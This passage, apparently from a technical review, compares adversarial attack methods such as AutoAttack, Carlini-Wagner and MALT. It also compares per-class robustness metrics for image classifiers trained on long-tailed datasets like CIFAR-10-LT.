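Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers on defences. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8. The median drop, calculated from their individual results, was 3.9 points. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81% from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

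They also ran nine tests on randomized classifiers, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over several passes. In all nine, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

The drops were uneven enough to change which defences ranked highest. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, the highest published robust accuracies were 68.7%, for a classifier by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, for Wang and Zhang's second one. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them 17th and 22nd. Madry and colleagues' much older method fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% and came tenth.

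This is good evidence for using a common test. It is weaker evidence of how AutoAttack compares with a well-run Carlini-Wagner attack, because the attacks in the original papers varied widely in quality and sometimes covered only part of the test set.

### AutoAttack against a 20-step Carlini-Wagner run

AutoAttack runs up to 20 separate searches per image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports 7,827 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes for an image on which every search fails. That is about 240 times as many passes as a 20-step Carlini-Wagner run, which makes one search with 20 passes of each kind. In the toy example, the Carlini-Wagner search missed the successful attack through class C. AutoAttack would have targeted C as well as B.

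Croce and Hein's margin-loss attack, which used 100 steps of size 2/255, was already stronger than the usual "CW" test. AutoAttack still gave lower accuracy on all 25 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers just mentioned. The median difference was 2.3 points, but it was at least 10 points for seven classifiers.

The gap is smaller on more recent models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Robust accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher under 100-step PGD on the margin loss than under AutoAttack. The range is narrow partly because the classifiers came from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, so a classifier that AutoAttack breaks would not have been there. Still, it seems reasonable to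 expect a gap of one or two points for an ordinary adversarially trained network. GAIRAT's 1.2-point gap on CIFAR-10-LT is consistent with this.

AutoAttack still isn't necessarily the stronger attack. Within a single run, robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under any of its four component attacks. But the 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack isn't one of them, and it may fool an image on which all four fail. In Croce and Hein's own results, PGD with momentum and a margin loss reduced the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' classifier to 40.21%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

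Evaluators can run both attacks on the same weights and count only the images the model still classifies correctly under both. The resulting accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under either attack alone. Papers that report the two attacks in separate columns could therefore give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy with only 40 more passes per image.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every classifier, which makes results comparable but may miss a weakness specific to one defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack.

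Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. Most of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but these were often reused from attacks that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, and usually attacked it with ordinary gradient descent on a better loss. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

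One of the thirteen, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, shows that a standard test can overestimate robustness. The defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes almost useless to an attack. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, mainly through Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Even that figure was too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on a sample of 500 images, accuracy fell to 8.0%.

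Croce and Hein accept the limitation and recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench makes some allowance for it too. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes how the leaderboard gives each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

The objection is weaker for most long-tailed methods. Balanced Softmax, TAET, DAFA, RobustLT and CGRm change the loss, the class weights or the training attack, but they produce an ordinary network with ordinary gradients, so an adaptive attack has little to exploit at test time. RoBal is a partial exception because its cosine classifier changes how the network computes its logits. A long-tailed method that added randomness, or cleaned up images before classifying them, would need an attack designed for it.

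The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks may also become outdated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defences without human help. For each defence, the model must produce 1,000 perturbed images within the budget, and its score depends on how far accuracy falls across all the defences. If language models become reliable at this, tailored attacks could become as routine as running AutoAttack.

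### Nine target classes

The two targeted components each try nine wrong classes, the ones with the highest logits on the unperturbed image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10-LT, but 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100-LT and 9 of 199 on the 200-class version of TinyImageNet-LT. Melamed and colleagues object that the classes with the highest logits aren't always the easiest targets.

On long-tailed data, another concern is that a classifier biased towards head classes might fill the list of targets with them. A rough calculation suggests that this would partly happen. Ordinary training tends to raise each class's logit by the logarithm of its number of training images, which is the bias that Balanced Softmax removes. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, this raises the largest class's logit by log 10, or 2.3, more than the smallest's. If the wrong-class logits are otherwise normally distributed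 with a standard deviation of 1, about five of the nine targets for a tail-class image would come from the 20 largest classes, compared with fewer than two without the bias. With a standard deviation of 2, between three and four would.

A target list with many head classes can still be a good one. If the bias raises a head class's logit, a smaller perturbation is enough to push it above the true class's logit, so the head class is an easier target. AutoAttack risks missing classes whose logits start low but rise quickly when the pixels change.

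Melamed and colleagues' attack, MALT, looks for such classes. It takes the 100 classes with the highest logits and ranks them by

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_j that of the candidate. The numerator is how far the candidate has to catch up and the denominator is how fast it can. For a linear classifier, the class with the lowest score is provably the one that the smallest L2 perturbation can reach. In the toy example, B scores 0.5 / 0.041, or about 12, and C scores 1.5 / 0.18, or about 8. MALT would therefore try C first, although B has the higher logit.

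MALT then runs targeted Auto-PGD on its nine top-ranked classes. Robust accuracy under MALT was 0 to 0.07 points lower than under AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 classifiers, and 0.02 to 0.06 points lower on five ImageNet classifiers. In one ImageNet example, the target class that worked had the 52nd-highest logit. So AutoAttack's choice of targets misses some successful attacks, but very few, even with a thousand classes.

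Those classifiers were all trained on balanced data. On CIFAR-100-LT, the list of target classes would depend on the training method, because plain adversarial training leaves the bias toward head classes in place and Balanced Softmax removes most of it. AutoAttack could therefore test one method slightly more thoroughly than the other. The effect is probably small, partly because the cross-entropy and Square attacks can push an image into any wrong class. Running MALT on both methods would settle the question, and on CIFAR-100 it takes less than a third of AutoAttack's time.

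### Cheaper tests, stronger tests and current use

*Less is More?*, a 2025 ablation study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured what each component of AutoAttack adds. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four classifiers, three of them conventionally robust. On those three, FAB and Square added no more than 0.2 points to the success rate of the two Auto-PGD attacks. For one WideResNet, the Auto-PGD attacks took 556 seconds, while the full sequence took 2,449 seconds to reach the same result.

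The fourth classifier was different because its defence works by obscuring gradients. Square raised the success rate on it from 75.6% to 86.5%. The last two attacks are therefore unnecessary if the gradients are sound, but the test is partly meant to find out whether they are sound.

Some researchers shorten AutoAttack anyway. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models tested. To save computation, the paper also cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. It treats every model the same way, so comparisons within the paper are fair, but its figures shouldn't be compared with results from the full version. On a hundred-class dataset, a quarter of the test set is only about 25 images per class, which is very few for a study of rare classes.

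Running time is less of a problem on long-tailed benchmarks than these timings suggest. Once the first attack succeeds on an image, AutoAttack skips the rest, so weak classifiers are quick to test. Melis and colleagues' fourth classifier needed about 1,800 passes per image, compared with about 6,700 for the WideResNet. Plain adversarial training keeps only 17% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, so AutoAttack would stop early on most images there too.

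*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack is too strong. AutoAttack reduced almost every classifier without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare, so the paper uses weaker attacks for its main results. That makes sense for a broad survey of ordinary classifiers. A weaker attack would also spread out the scores of defences, but the differences could reflect resistance to that attack alone. If two methods both have almost no robustness in the tail, a test should give both a low score.

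Liu and colleagues built stronger tests with a program that assembles its own sequence of attacks. In each round, the program adds the attack and number of iterations that make the classifier misclassify the most additional images per iteration. They built two sequences, one for each type of budget, and ran them unchanged on 45 defences from RobustBench. The sequences did at least as well as existing combinations of attacks, including AutoAttack, on all but one defence. For 29 defences, the measured accuracy was lower than anyone had found before.

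Xie and colleagues instead changed the loss, maximising the gap between the highest wrong-class probability and the true class's probability. Each probability depends on all the logits, so the gradient does too, whereas the gradient of the ordinary margin loss depends on only two. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, this attack gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 of their classifiers, though never by more than 0.15 points, and took about a quarter of the time.

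They also ran 17 attacks in sequence on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers to see how much AutoAttack had missed. Nine scored within 0.2 points of their AutoAttack accuracy. The tenth fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, and dropped from third place to fifth. AutoAttack can therefore rank two close methods in the wrong order, though this should be uncommon for conventional classifiers that differ by more than about a point.

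AutoAttack remains the usual reference in 2026. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. The newer tests are faster and slightly stronger, but most earlier figures come from AutoAttack, so a new method needs an AutoAttack figure for comparison.

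## The cases for one average, for separate class groups and for class-balanced scores

Every score in this section comes from the same attack run, so reporting all of them takes no more compute than reporting one. Researchers disagree about which score to use when ranking methods.

Some notation helps. Class i has m_i test images and robust accuracy R_i. There are C classes and M test images in total.

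### One average over all classes

The all-class average is the default, so few papers argue for it, but there is a good case for it. The standard test sets are balanced, so a rare class already counts as much as a common one. The average also uses every test image, so it varies less by chance than accuracy on a few classes.

It needs no cut-off between head and tail either, which makes it easier to compare across papers. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, tested plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, as Zhao and colleagues did. The two groups used different networks, but their all-class figures under AutoAttack were close, at 27.57% and 28.90%. Their tail-class figures were 1.0% and 15.48%. Cho and colleagues count only the last class, trucks, as the tail, while Zhao and colleagues count eight classes. (Cho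 and colleagues measure tail accuracy under PGD, so their figure under AutoAttack would probably be even lower.)

The usual objection to a single average is that a gain in one class can cancel a loss in another. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, complain that a single aggregate conceals how robustness is distributed across classes. Weighting classes equally doesn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues' 28.90%, for example, conceals a wide gap between head and tail classes.

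### Separate figures for head and tail classes

The simplest reason to report rare classes separately is that they may be the ones people care about. *TAET* gives research on rare diseases as an example.

Zhang and colleagues add the security argument that an attacker doesn't have to follow class frequencies and can target tail classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar point about balanced data in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They wrote that an attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class, which in autonomous driving might be "human".

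It is worth working out which score this argument supports. Suppose an attacker picks images from class i with probability q_i. The classifier's accuracy against that attacker is

Σ q_i · R_i

If the attacker picks classes at random, the relevant score is the all-class average. If the attacker picks at random among the rare classes, it is tail-class accuracy. But an attacker who wants as many errors as possible would always pick the class with the lowest robust accuracy R_i, whether or not it is rare. The argument therefore supports tail-class accuracy if the attacker knows which classes are rare but not which are weak, or gains more from errors on rare classes. It supports worst-class accuracy if the attacker knows which classes are weak and wants only to cause as many errors as possible.

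The argument also assumes that the attacker can choose which class to attack, which is true of someone who tampers with road signs but not of someone who alters a particular patient's scan. An attacker might also want images from other classes misread as a rare class, for example to set off a false alarm. None of these scores measures that, because R_i depends only on images that belong to class i.

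### What Cho and colleagues found in the tail

Cho and colleagues report tail-class accuracy next to all-class accuracy throughout. Their tail is the last 10 of 100 classes on CIFAR-100-LT and the last 20 of 200 on TinyImageNet-LT. The tail figures changed what they could conclude and how they designed their method.

On CIFAR-10-LT, AWP had higher all-class accuracy than RoBal under AutoAttack (30.35% against 28.83%). Under PGD, however, AWP classified only 0.2% of trucks correctly, while RoBal classified 33.1% correctly.

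The tail figures also showed how much harm overlong training does. Robust accuracy often peaks during adversarial training and then declines. Cho and colleagues tested each model both at its peak all-class accuracy under PGD and at the end of training:

| Method | All classes, peak (%) | All classes, end (%) | Trucks, peak (%) | Trucks, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 35.33 | 28.04 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
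| REAT | 35.98 | 28.67 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| AT-BSL | 35.87 | 29.40 | 22.0 | 8.7 |

Each method lost about 7 points overall but 13 to 18 on trucks. A paper that tests only final models could therefore report less than half the tail-class accuracy that a method reached earlier in training.

Another finding is that adversarial training can make a rare class less robust than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10-LT with a small budget of 2/255, although adversarial training still helped on average. They explain it with a simple two-class model. Each of n features follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +η for the head class and −η for the tail class, and the head class is r times as common. The best classifier adds up the features and predicts the head class if the sum is above a threshold:

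- Without an attack, the best threshold is −ln r / (2η).
- Against an attack that can move each feature by ε, it is −ln r / (2(η − ε)).

The tail class lies on the negative side, so both thresholds shift towards it, the second further than the first. The attack brings the two classes closer together, which makes their features less useful for telling them apart, so the classifier relies more on which class is common. If ε is half of η, the attack doubles the shift.

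Tail-class accuracy also led them to a teacher model that anyone selecting by all-class accuracy would have rejected. They built a balanced dataset from CIFAR-100-LT by discarding head-class images and repeating tail-class ones, then ran adversarial training on it for 30 epochs. Of the four models they compared under PGD, the resulting model had the lowest all-class accuracy (14.94%, against 18.04% for AT-BSL) but the highest tail-class accuracy (14.1%, against 12.4%). They used each of the four as a teacher, whose predictions a second model learns to imitate while it trains on the full long-tailed data. The model trained on balanced data was the best teacher, and with it the second model reached 22.42% over all classes and 17.9% on the tail.

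### Where to draw the line

Tail-class accuracy depends on a cut-off, and the usual justifications for it are weak. Zhang and colleagues appeal to the 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of the classes hold about 80% of the data, but in their benchmarks the largest fifth holds 59% of the training images (CIFAR-10-LT) and about 41% (CIFAR-100-LT).

Counting only the last class as the tail avoids calling a class with 2,096 images rare, but it makes the result depend on which class is last. On CIFAR-10-LT that class is trucks, and *DAFA* (2024) treats the non-animal classes of CIFAR-10 as the easy ones. Cho and colleagues' tail figure therefore measures the effect of rarity on an easy class and can't show how a method handles a class that is both rare and hard. They acknowledge that classes differ in intrinsic difficulty and leave the problem to future work.

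### Balanced robustness

*TAET* objects that work on long-tailed robustness still relies on ordinary accuracy. It proposes balanced robustness as a standard measure and expects it to be especially useful in medicine:

balanced robustness = (1/C) · Σ R_i

*TAET* defines R_i as the true positives for class i divided by the sum of its true positives and false negatives. Every test image of class i is one or the other, so R_i is the class's robust accuracy.

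An ordinary all-class figure counts images, so it weights each class by its share of the test set:

share of images correct = Σ (m_i / M) · R_i

If every class has m test images, then M = C · m and every weight is m / (C · m) = 1/C, so the two formulas are identical. Balanced robustness therefore equals the all-class average on a balanced test set, and earlier papers that used such test sets were already reporting it.

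When the classes differ in size, the gap is

share of images correct − balanced robustness = Σ (m_i / M − 1/C) · (R_i − balanced robustness)

This is positive when the larger test classes tend to be the more robust ones, as they usually are on long-tailed data.

*TAET* reports different balanced and standard accuracies for CIFAR-10-LT. On unperturbed images, for example, AT-BSL has a balanced accuracy of 72.74% and a standard accuracy of 77.74%. If both figures come from the same model, the test set can't have been balanced.

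The printed class accuracies also suggest that the test set was long-tailed. With 1,000 images per class, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.1%, but AT-BSL's accuracy on dogs is 58.63%, which is 163 out of 278. All 22 accuracies printed for trucks are whole percentages, as they would be with exactly 100 trucks. Cutting the test set to an imbalance ratio of 10, with the same formula as for the training set, gives 278 dogs, 215 frogs, 166 horses, 129 ships and 100 trucks. Most of the printed percentages fit these sizes. *TAET* therefore almost certainly used a long-tailed test set of 4,084 images, about a quarter of them airplanes.

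On such a test set, the choice of score matters a great deal. These are *TAET*'s AutoAttack results for AT-BSL:

| Imbalance ratio | Balanced robustness (%) | Share of test images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.26 | 34.99 |
| 20 | 21.46 | 36.40 |
| 50 | 19.79 | 44.19 |
| 100 | 18.29 | 45.78 |

As the data became more imbalanced, AT-BSL's average per-class accuracy fell, but the share of images it classified correctly rose. This is probably because the test set also became more imbalanced, so a larger share of its images came from the easy head classes. From the right-hand column alone, AT-BSL would seem to benefit from imbalance.

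The choice of score can also change which method ranks higher. At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET beats AT-BSL on unperturbed images by 1.93 points in balanced accuracy but trails it by 1.43 points in standard accuracy. Under AutoAttack, TAET leads on both scores.

Balanced robustness is therefore the right correction for a long-tailed test set. It estimates the same quantity that other papers get from the full balanced test set, but less precisely because the rare classes have few images. For CIFAR-10-LT, keeping all 10,000 test images is simpler.

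A balanced test set may not be practical for real collections. *TAET* also uses DermaMNIST, which has 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories and an imbalance ratio of 58.66. A balanced test set could include no more images of each category than the rarest one has. Balanced scores also help identify classifiers that have learned very little. With seven categories, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image gets a balanced accuracy of one seventh, or 14.3%, however common that answer is. TRADES did not do much better, reaching 18.89% on unperturbed DermaMNIST images.

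### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy, the lowest R_i, comes from research on fairness across classes, which mostly uses balanced training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that an adversarially trained network had 67% robust accuracy on automobiles and 17% on cats, although both classes had the same number of training images. They proposed "equalized robustness", meaning that every class should be about as robust as the average.

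Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, argue for judging a classifier by its weakest class. A system that recognises street signs could have 99% average accuracy and still never recognise a stop sign. Their training method samples images from a class more often when the loss on that class is high. On balanced CIFAR-10, it raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered the average from 51.38% to 50.14%. That is 85 more correct answers in the weakest class and 124 fewer across the whole test set. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one very unreliable class is than several slightly less reliable ones.

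The weakness of this score is that a single intrinsically hard class can determine it. Shah and colleagues computed a certified robustness score for each class, which is a guaranteed lower limit and requires no attack. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 models they examined, which they take as a sign that the difficulty comes from the data. Benz and colleagues also found very similar patterns of strong and weak classes across network architectures, and they suggest that cats do badly because they look like dogs.

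Cats are the fourth-largest class in CIFAR-10-LT. If they have the lowest accuracy, a method could double its accuracy on trucks without changing its worst-class score. According to *DAFA*, the classifier is biased towards head classes in ordinary long-tailed classification, and towards classes that resemble the true one in adversarial training. Worst-class accuracy can't distinguish these two biases.

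*TAET* treats this as a reason to look beyond class size. Its training loss identifies weak classes by their average loss, because methods based on the number of images can miss a weak class like cats. This makes sense if the goal is a classifier with no weak classes. But worst-class accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method handles rarity, because the worst class may not be a rare one.

Worst-class accuracy can also fall to zero. Pethick and colleagues found that the worst class had zero robust accuracy on balanced CIFAR-100, where the average was 28%. On CIFAR-100-LT, several methods could easily tie at zero. Pethick and colleagues also report the average over the worst 20% of classes, which is less likely to be zero. They label it "20% tail", but these classes are chosen for low accuracy, not rarity, so the figure isn't comparable with tail-class accuracy on long-tailed data.

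*WAT* (2023) and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) each propose a measure that combines average and worst-class accuracy. Shah and colleagues take the average and subtract λ times the gap between the best and worst classes. Any such measure requires choosing how much weight to give the worst class relative to the average.

### One classifier under seven scores

The table shows invented robust accuracies for a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the class sizes in a test set subsampled to an imbalance ratio of 10, as in *TAET*.

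| Class | Robust accuracy (%) | Images in the cut test set |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80 | 1,000 |
| Automobile | 76 | 774 |
| Bird | 36 | 599 |
| Cat | 12 | 464 |
| Deer | 24 | 359 |
| Dog | 26 | 278 |
| Frog | 30 | 215 |
| Horse | 28 | 166 |
| Ship | 20 | 129 |
| Truck | 16 | 100 |

One possible change to the classifier, change A, adds 3 points on airplanes and subtracts 3 on trucks. Another, change B, adds 4 points on cats and subtracts 8 on dogs.

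| Score (%) | Original | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-class accuracy, balanced test set | 34.8 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Balanced robustness, either test set | 34.8 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| Share of images correct, cut test set | 48.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| Head classes (first two) | 78.0 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Tail classes (last eight) | 24.0 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Last class only | 16.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
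| Worst class | 12.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

Change A moves accuracy from the rarest class, trucks, to the most common one. All-class accuracy, balanced robustness and worst-class accuracy stay the same, and the share of images classified correctly on the cut test set goes up. Only last-class accuracy drops clearly, since tail-class accuracy averages the loss on trucks over eight classes and falls by just 0.4 points.

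Change B looks like a clear success by worst-class accuracy and a small loss by most other scores. The last-class figure does not change. Tail-class accuracy falls slightly, but it does not show that one class improved while another lost twice as much as the first gained.

A penalty on the gap between classes can raise a classifier's score when its accuracy falls. If accuracy on airplanes fell from 80% to 76% and nothing else changed, the average would drop by 0.4 points and the gap would shrink by 4 points. Shah and colleagues' formula would then give the classifier a higher score for any λ above 0.1.

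Reporting the accuracy for each class would remove the need to choose among these summaries. A paper on CIFAR-10-LT has room to print all ten accuracies, and a paper with 100 or 200 classes could use a plot or an online file.

### Questions of fact behind the choice

How much an error on a rare class matters is partly a value judgement. But the choice of score also depends on questions that people can check:

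- Are the test classes the same size? If they are, balanced robustness adds nothing to the all-class average. If they aren't, the share of images correct can rise while most classes get worse.
- Can an attacker choose the class, and does the attacker know which classes are weak? Without a choice, the right weights are the class frequencies in actual use, which may match neither the training set nor a balanced test set.
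- Is a tail class weak because it is rare or because it is hard? Researchers could test this by changing which classes are rare. If trucks had 5,000 training images and airplanes 100, a method that really helps rare classes should help airplanes.
- Do the scores favour different methods in practice, and by more than chance would produce? If they hardly ever do, the all-class average is enough for ranking methods, although a user would still want to know which classes are weak.

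## Whether false gains from logit scaling survive each attack

Some methods for long-tailed data rescale a classifier's logits to make it more likely to predict rare classes. Rescaling can also weaken attacks that use cross-entropy, making the classifier look more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues described this problem for long-tailed data in the 2021 paper that introduced RoBal.

### The RoBal study

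Wu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with 15 variants, most of which use techniques from ordinary long-tailed classification. Some change the training loss, some briefly retrain the last layer, and some alter the last layer's output only at test time. Every classifier was a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50.

The last layer computes the logit of class i as z_i = W_i · f. Here f is the list of features that the rest of the network extracts from the image, and W_i is the list of weights for class i. These are five of the 16 results, with accuracy in percent:

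| Method | Change | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | 62.33 | 29.30 | 28.15 |
| Classifier re-scaling | Divides W_i by n_i^0.3 at test time | 73.84 | 39.05 | 28.23 |
| Classifier normalisation | Divides W_i by its squared length at test time | 72.70 | 36.57 | 29.77 |
| Re-weighting | Gives rare classes more weight in the training loss | 64.33 | 34.53 | 29.01 |
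| Class-aware bias | Subtracts log n_i from each logit at test time | 74.25 | 31.95 | 30.45 |

Re-scaling raised accuracy by 9.75 points under PGD but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack, or eight images in 10,000. It ranked first of the 16 under PGD and eleventh under AutoAttack. Normalisation gained 7.27 points under PGD and 1.62 under AutoAttack, and re-weighting gained 5.23 and 0.86, so a small part of their improvement may be real.

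The last row shows that correcting for class size doesn't have to cause this problem. Class-aware bias, which shifts the logits instead of multiplying them, improved accuracy on unaltered images slightly more than re-scaling did, and its gains were similar under PGD (2.65 points) and AutoAttack (2.30 points).

According to their supplement, Wu and colleagues ran only the two forms of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack, because FAB and Square found few further errors. Adding FAB and Square could only have lowered the AutoAttack figures, so it would not have narrowed the gap between PGD and AutoAttack.

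### Two ways to weaken a cross-entropy attack

For an image of true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −z_y + log Σ_i e^(z_i)

Raising the logit of a wrong class i increases the loss at a rate of p_i, the probability that the classifier gives to that class. Raising the true class's logit changes the loss at a rate of p_y − 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient with respect to the features is

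∇_f L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (W_i − W_y)

Each term of the gradient pushes the features away from the true class and towards one wrong class, and the push is stronger when that wrong class has a higher predicted probability. PGD passes this gradient back through the network to the pixels and keeps only the sign at each pixel.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and two features. The true class is A, the logits of A, B and C are 5, 3 and 1, and

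W_B − W_A = (1, 0) and W_C − W_A = (−1, 1).

The table shows how the gradient changes when we multiply all the logits by the same number. It leaves out the factor by which the weights grow or shrink, since that doesn't affect the gradient's direction.

| Logits multiplied by | p_B | p_C | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.327 | (0.007, 0.327) |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.016 | (0.101, 0.016) |
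| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | (2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸) |
| 100 | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | (0, 0) |

**Large logits make the gradient vanish.** In the bottom row, p_B is about 10⁻⁸⁷, but the single-precision numbers that most networks use can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computed p_B is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. At a factor of 10, rounding already makes the computed p_A exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that should lower A's logit.

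With exact arithmetic, large logits would not be a problem. The gradient in the third row is tiny, but it points almost exactly towards B, the strongest rival class, which is the direction the Carlini-Wagner attack would take.

**Small logits make the gradient ignore the image.** In the top row, the three classes have almost equal probabilities, so the gradient gives B and C nearly the same weight. With C classes in total, it approaches

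(average of all W_i) − W_y

which is the same for every image of class y. In the example, moving the features by a distance of 2 towards B is enough to change the prediction. The direction in the top row barely closes the gap to B and needs a distance of about 4 to reach C. If the perturbation budget allowed a distance of 3, the attack would fail even though a successful perturbation existed.

PGD then no longer depends on which wrong class is closest. Wu and colleagues conclude that it effectively becomes a single-step attack, because the direction stays fixed throughout. This seems too strong, because only the direction in which the features move is fixed, and the pixel changes that move them that way can still differ at every step.

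### The test of uniform rescaling

To isolate the effect, Wu and colleagues divided all the weights in the last layer by 10^κ at test time and varied κ. This multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so the classifier's true robustness can't change.

Accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack did not change with the logit scale. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near κ = 0, the original scale, and rose as the logits grew or shrank. It levelled off as they shrank further, which is consistent with an attack whose direction no longer depends on the image.

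As the logits grew, the share of zeros in the gradient levelled off at about the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues contrast this with the nearly 100% that Croce and Hein had found in a similar test. Images that the classifier already gets wrong still have a nonzero gradient, and the results probably differ because Croce and Hein counted only correctly classified images.

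AutoAttack's result stays the same mainly because its DLR loss cancels the scale of the logits. Its cross-entropy component has the same weakness as PGD.

### Uniform rescaling and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner attack raises the margin loss. If we multiply every logit by a positive number c, the strongest wrong class stays the same and the loss becomes

L_c = max over i ≠ y of (c · z_i) − c · z_y = c · L

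Its gradient is c∇L, and

sign(c∇L) = sign(∇L).

The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes every pixel as before. In the three-class example, the gradient is (0.01, 0), (1, 0) or (100, 0), depending on the scale, and always points towards B.

Croce and Hein nevertheless warn that the margin loss is not scale-invariant and that extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient. Both statements are true, since the loss changes with c and a computer can't store arbitrarily small numbers. In single precision, however, c would have to be below about 10⁻⁴² to turn a pixel's gradient of 0.001 into zero. In half precision, which some researchers use for speed, dividing the logits by a few tens of thousands would be enough.

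The argument also depends on the sign step. The original Carlini-Wagner attack adds c · f to a distance penalty and searches for a suitable c. Multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect on that sum as multiplying c by 100, so the search has to find a new c.

A classifier by Atzmon and colleagues provides a practical test, although on balanced data. Its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient is zero for almost every pixel. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 81.30%. Croce and Hein's 100-step PGD reduced this to 78.94% with cross-entropy and 40.28% with the margin loss, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits before computing cross-entropy made PGD with that loss much more effective.

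Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, got nearly the same results with their own version of PGD, 79.12% under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the margin loss. They point out that the margin loss avoids the exponentials that cause cross-entropy to round to zero. It also ignores all but two of the logits, which they consider a weakness.

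Their alternative keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step to limit rounding errors. It gave lower accuracy than the margin loss on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The exception was Atzmon and colleagues' classifier, where the two losses differed by only 0.05 points. So cross-entropy can be the better attack loss once the logits are suitably scaled.

### Rescaling some classes more than others

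The methods in Wu and colleagues' table don't multiply every logit by the same number. Re-scaling divides the logit of class i by n_i^0.3, which is 12.9 for airplanes (5,000 training images) and 4.0 for trucks (100 images). Suppose a picture of a truck has a logit of 3 for airplane and 2 for truck. Re-scaling changes these to 0.23 and 0.50, so the classifier now gets the image right.

We can split this change into two parts:

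- All the logits shrink by a factor of about 7.2, the geometric mean of the ten divisors. This changes no decisions but weakens PGD.
- Relative to that average, the airplane logit shrinks by a further factor of 1.8 and the truck logit grows by 1.8. This moves the decision boundary and produces a different classifier, whose true robustness may be higher or lower.

The first part does not affect the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second part should not produce a false gain under this attack either, because the attack uses the margin of the new classifier. The same is true of normalisation. Dividing W_i by its squared length inverts its length, so the tail classes, which tend to have short weight vectors, end up with long ones.

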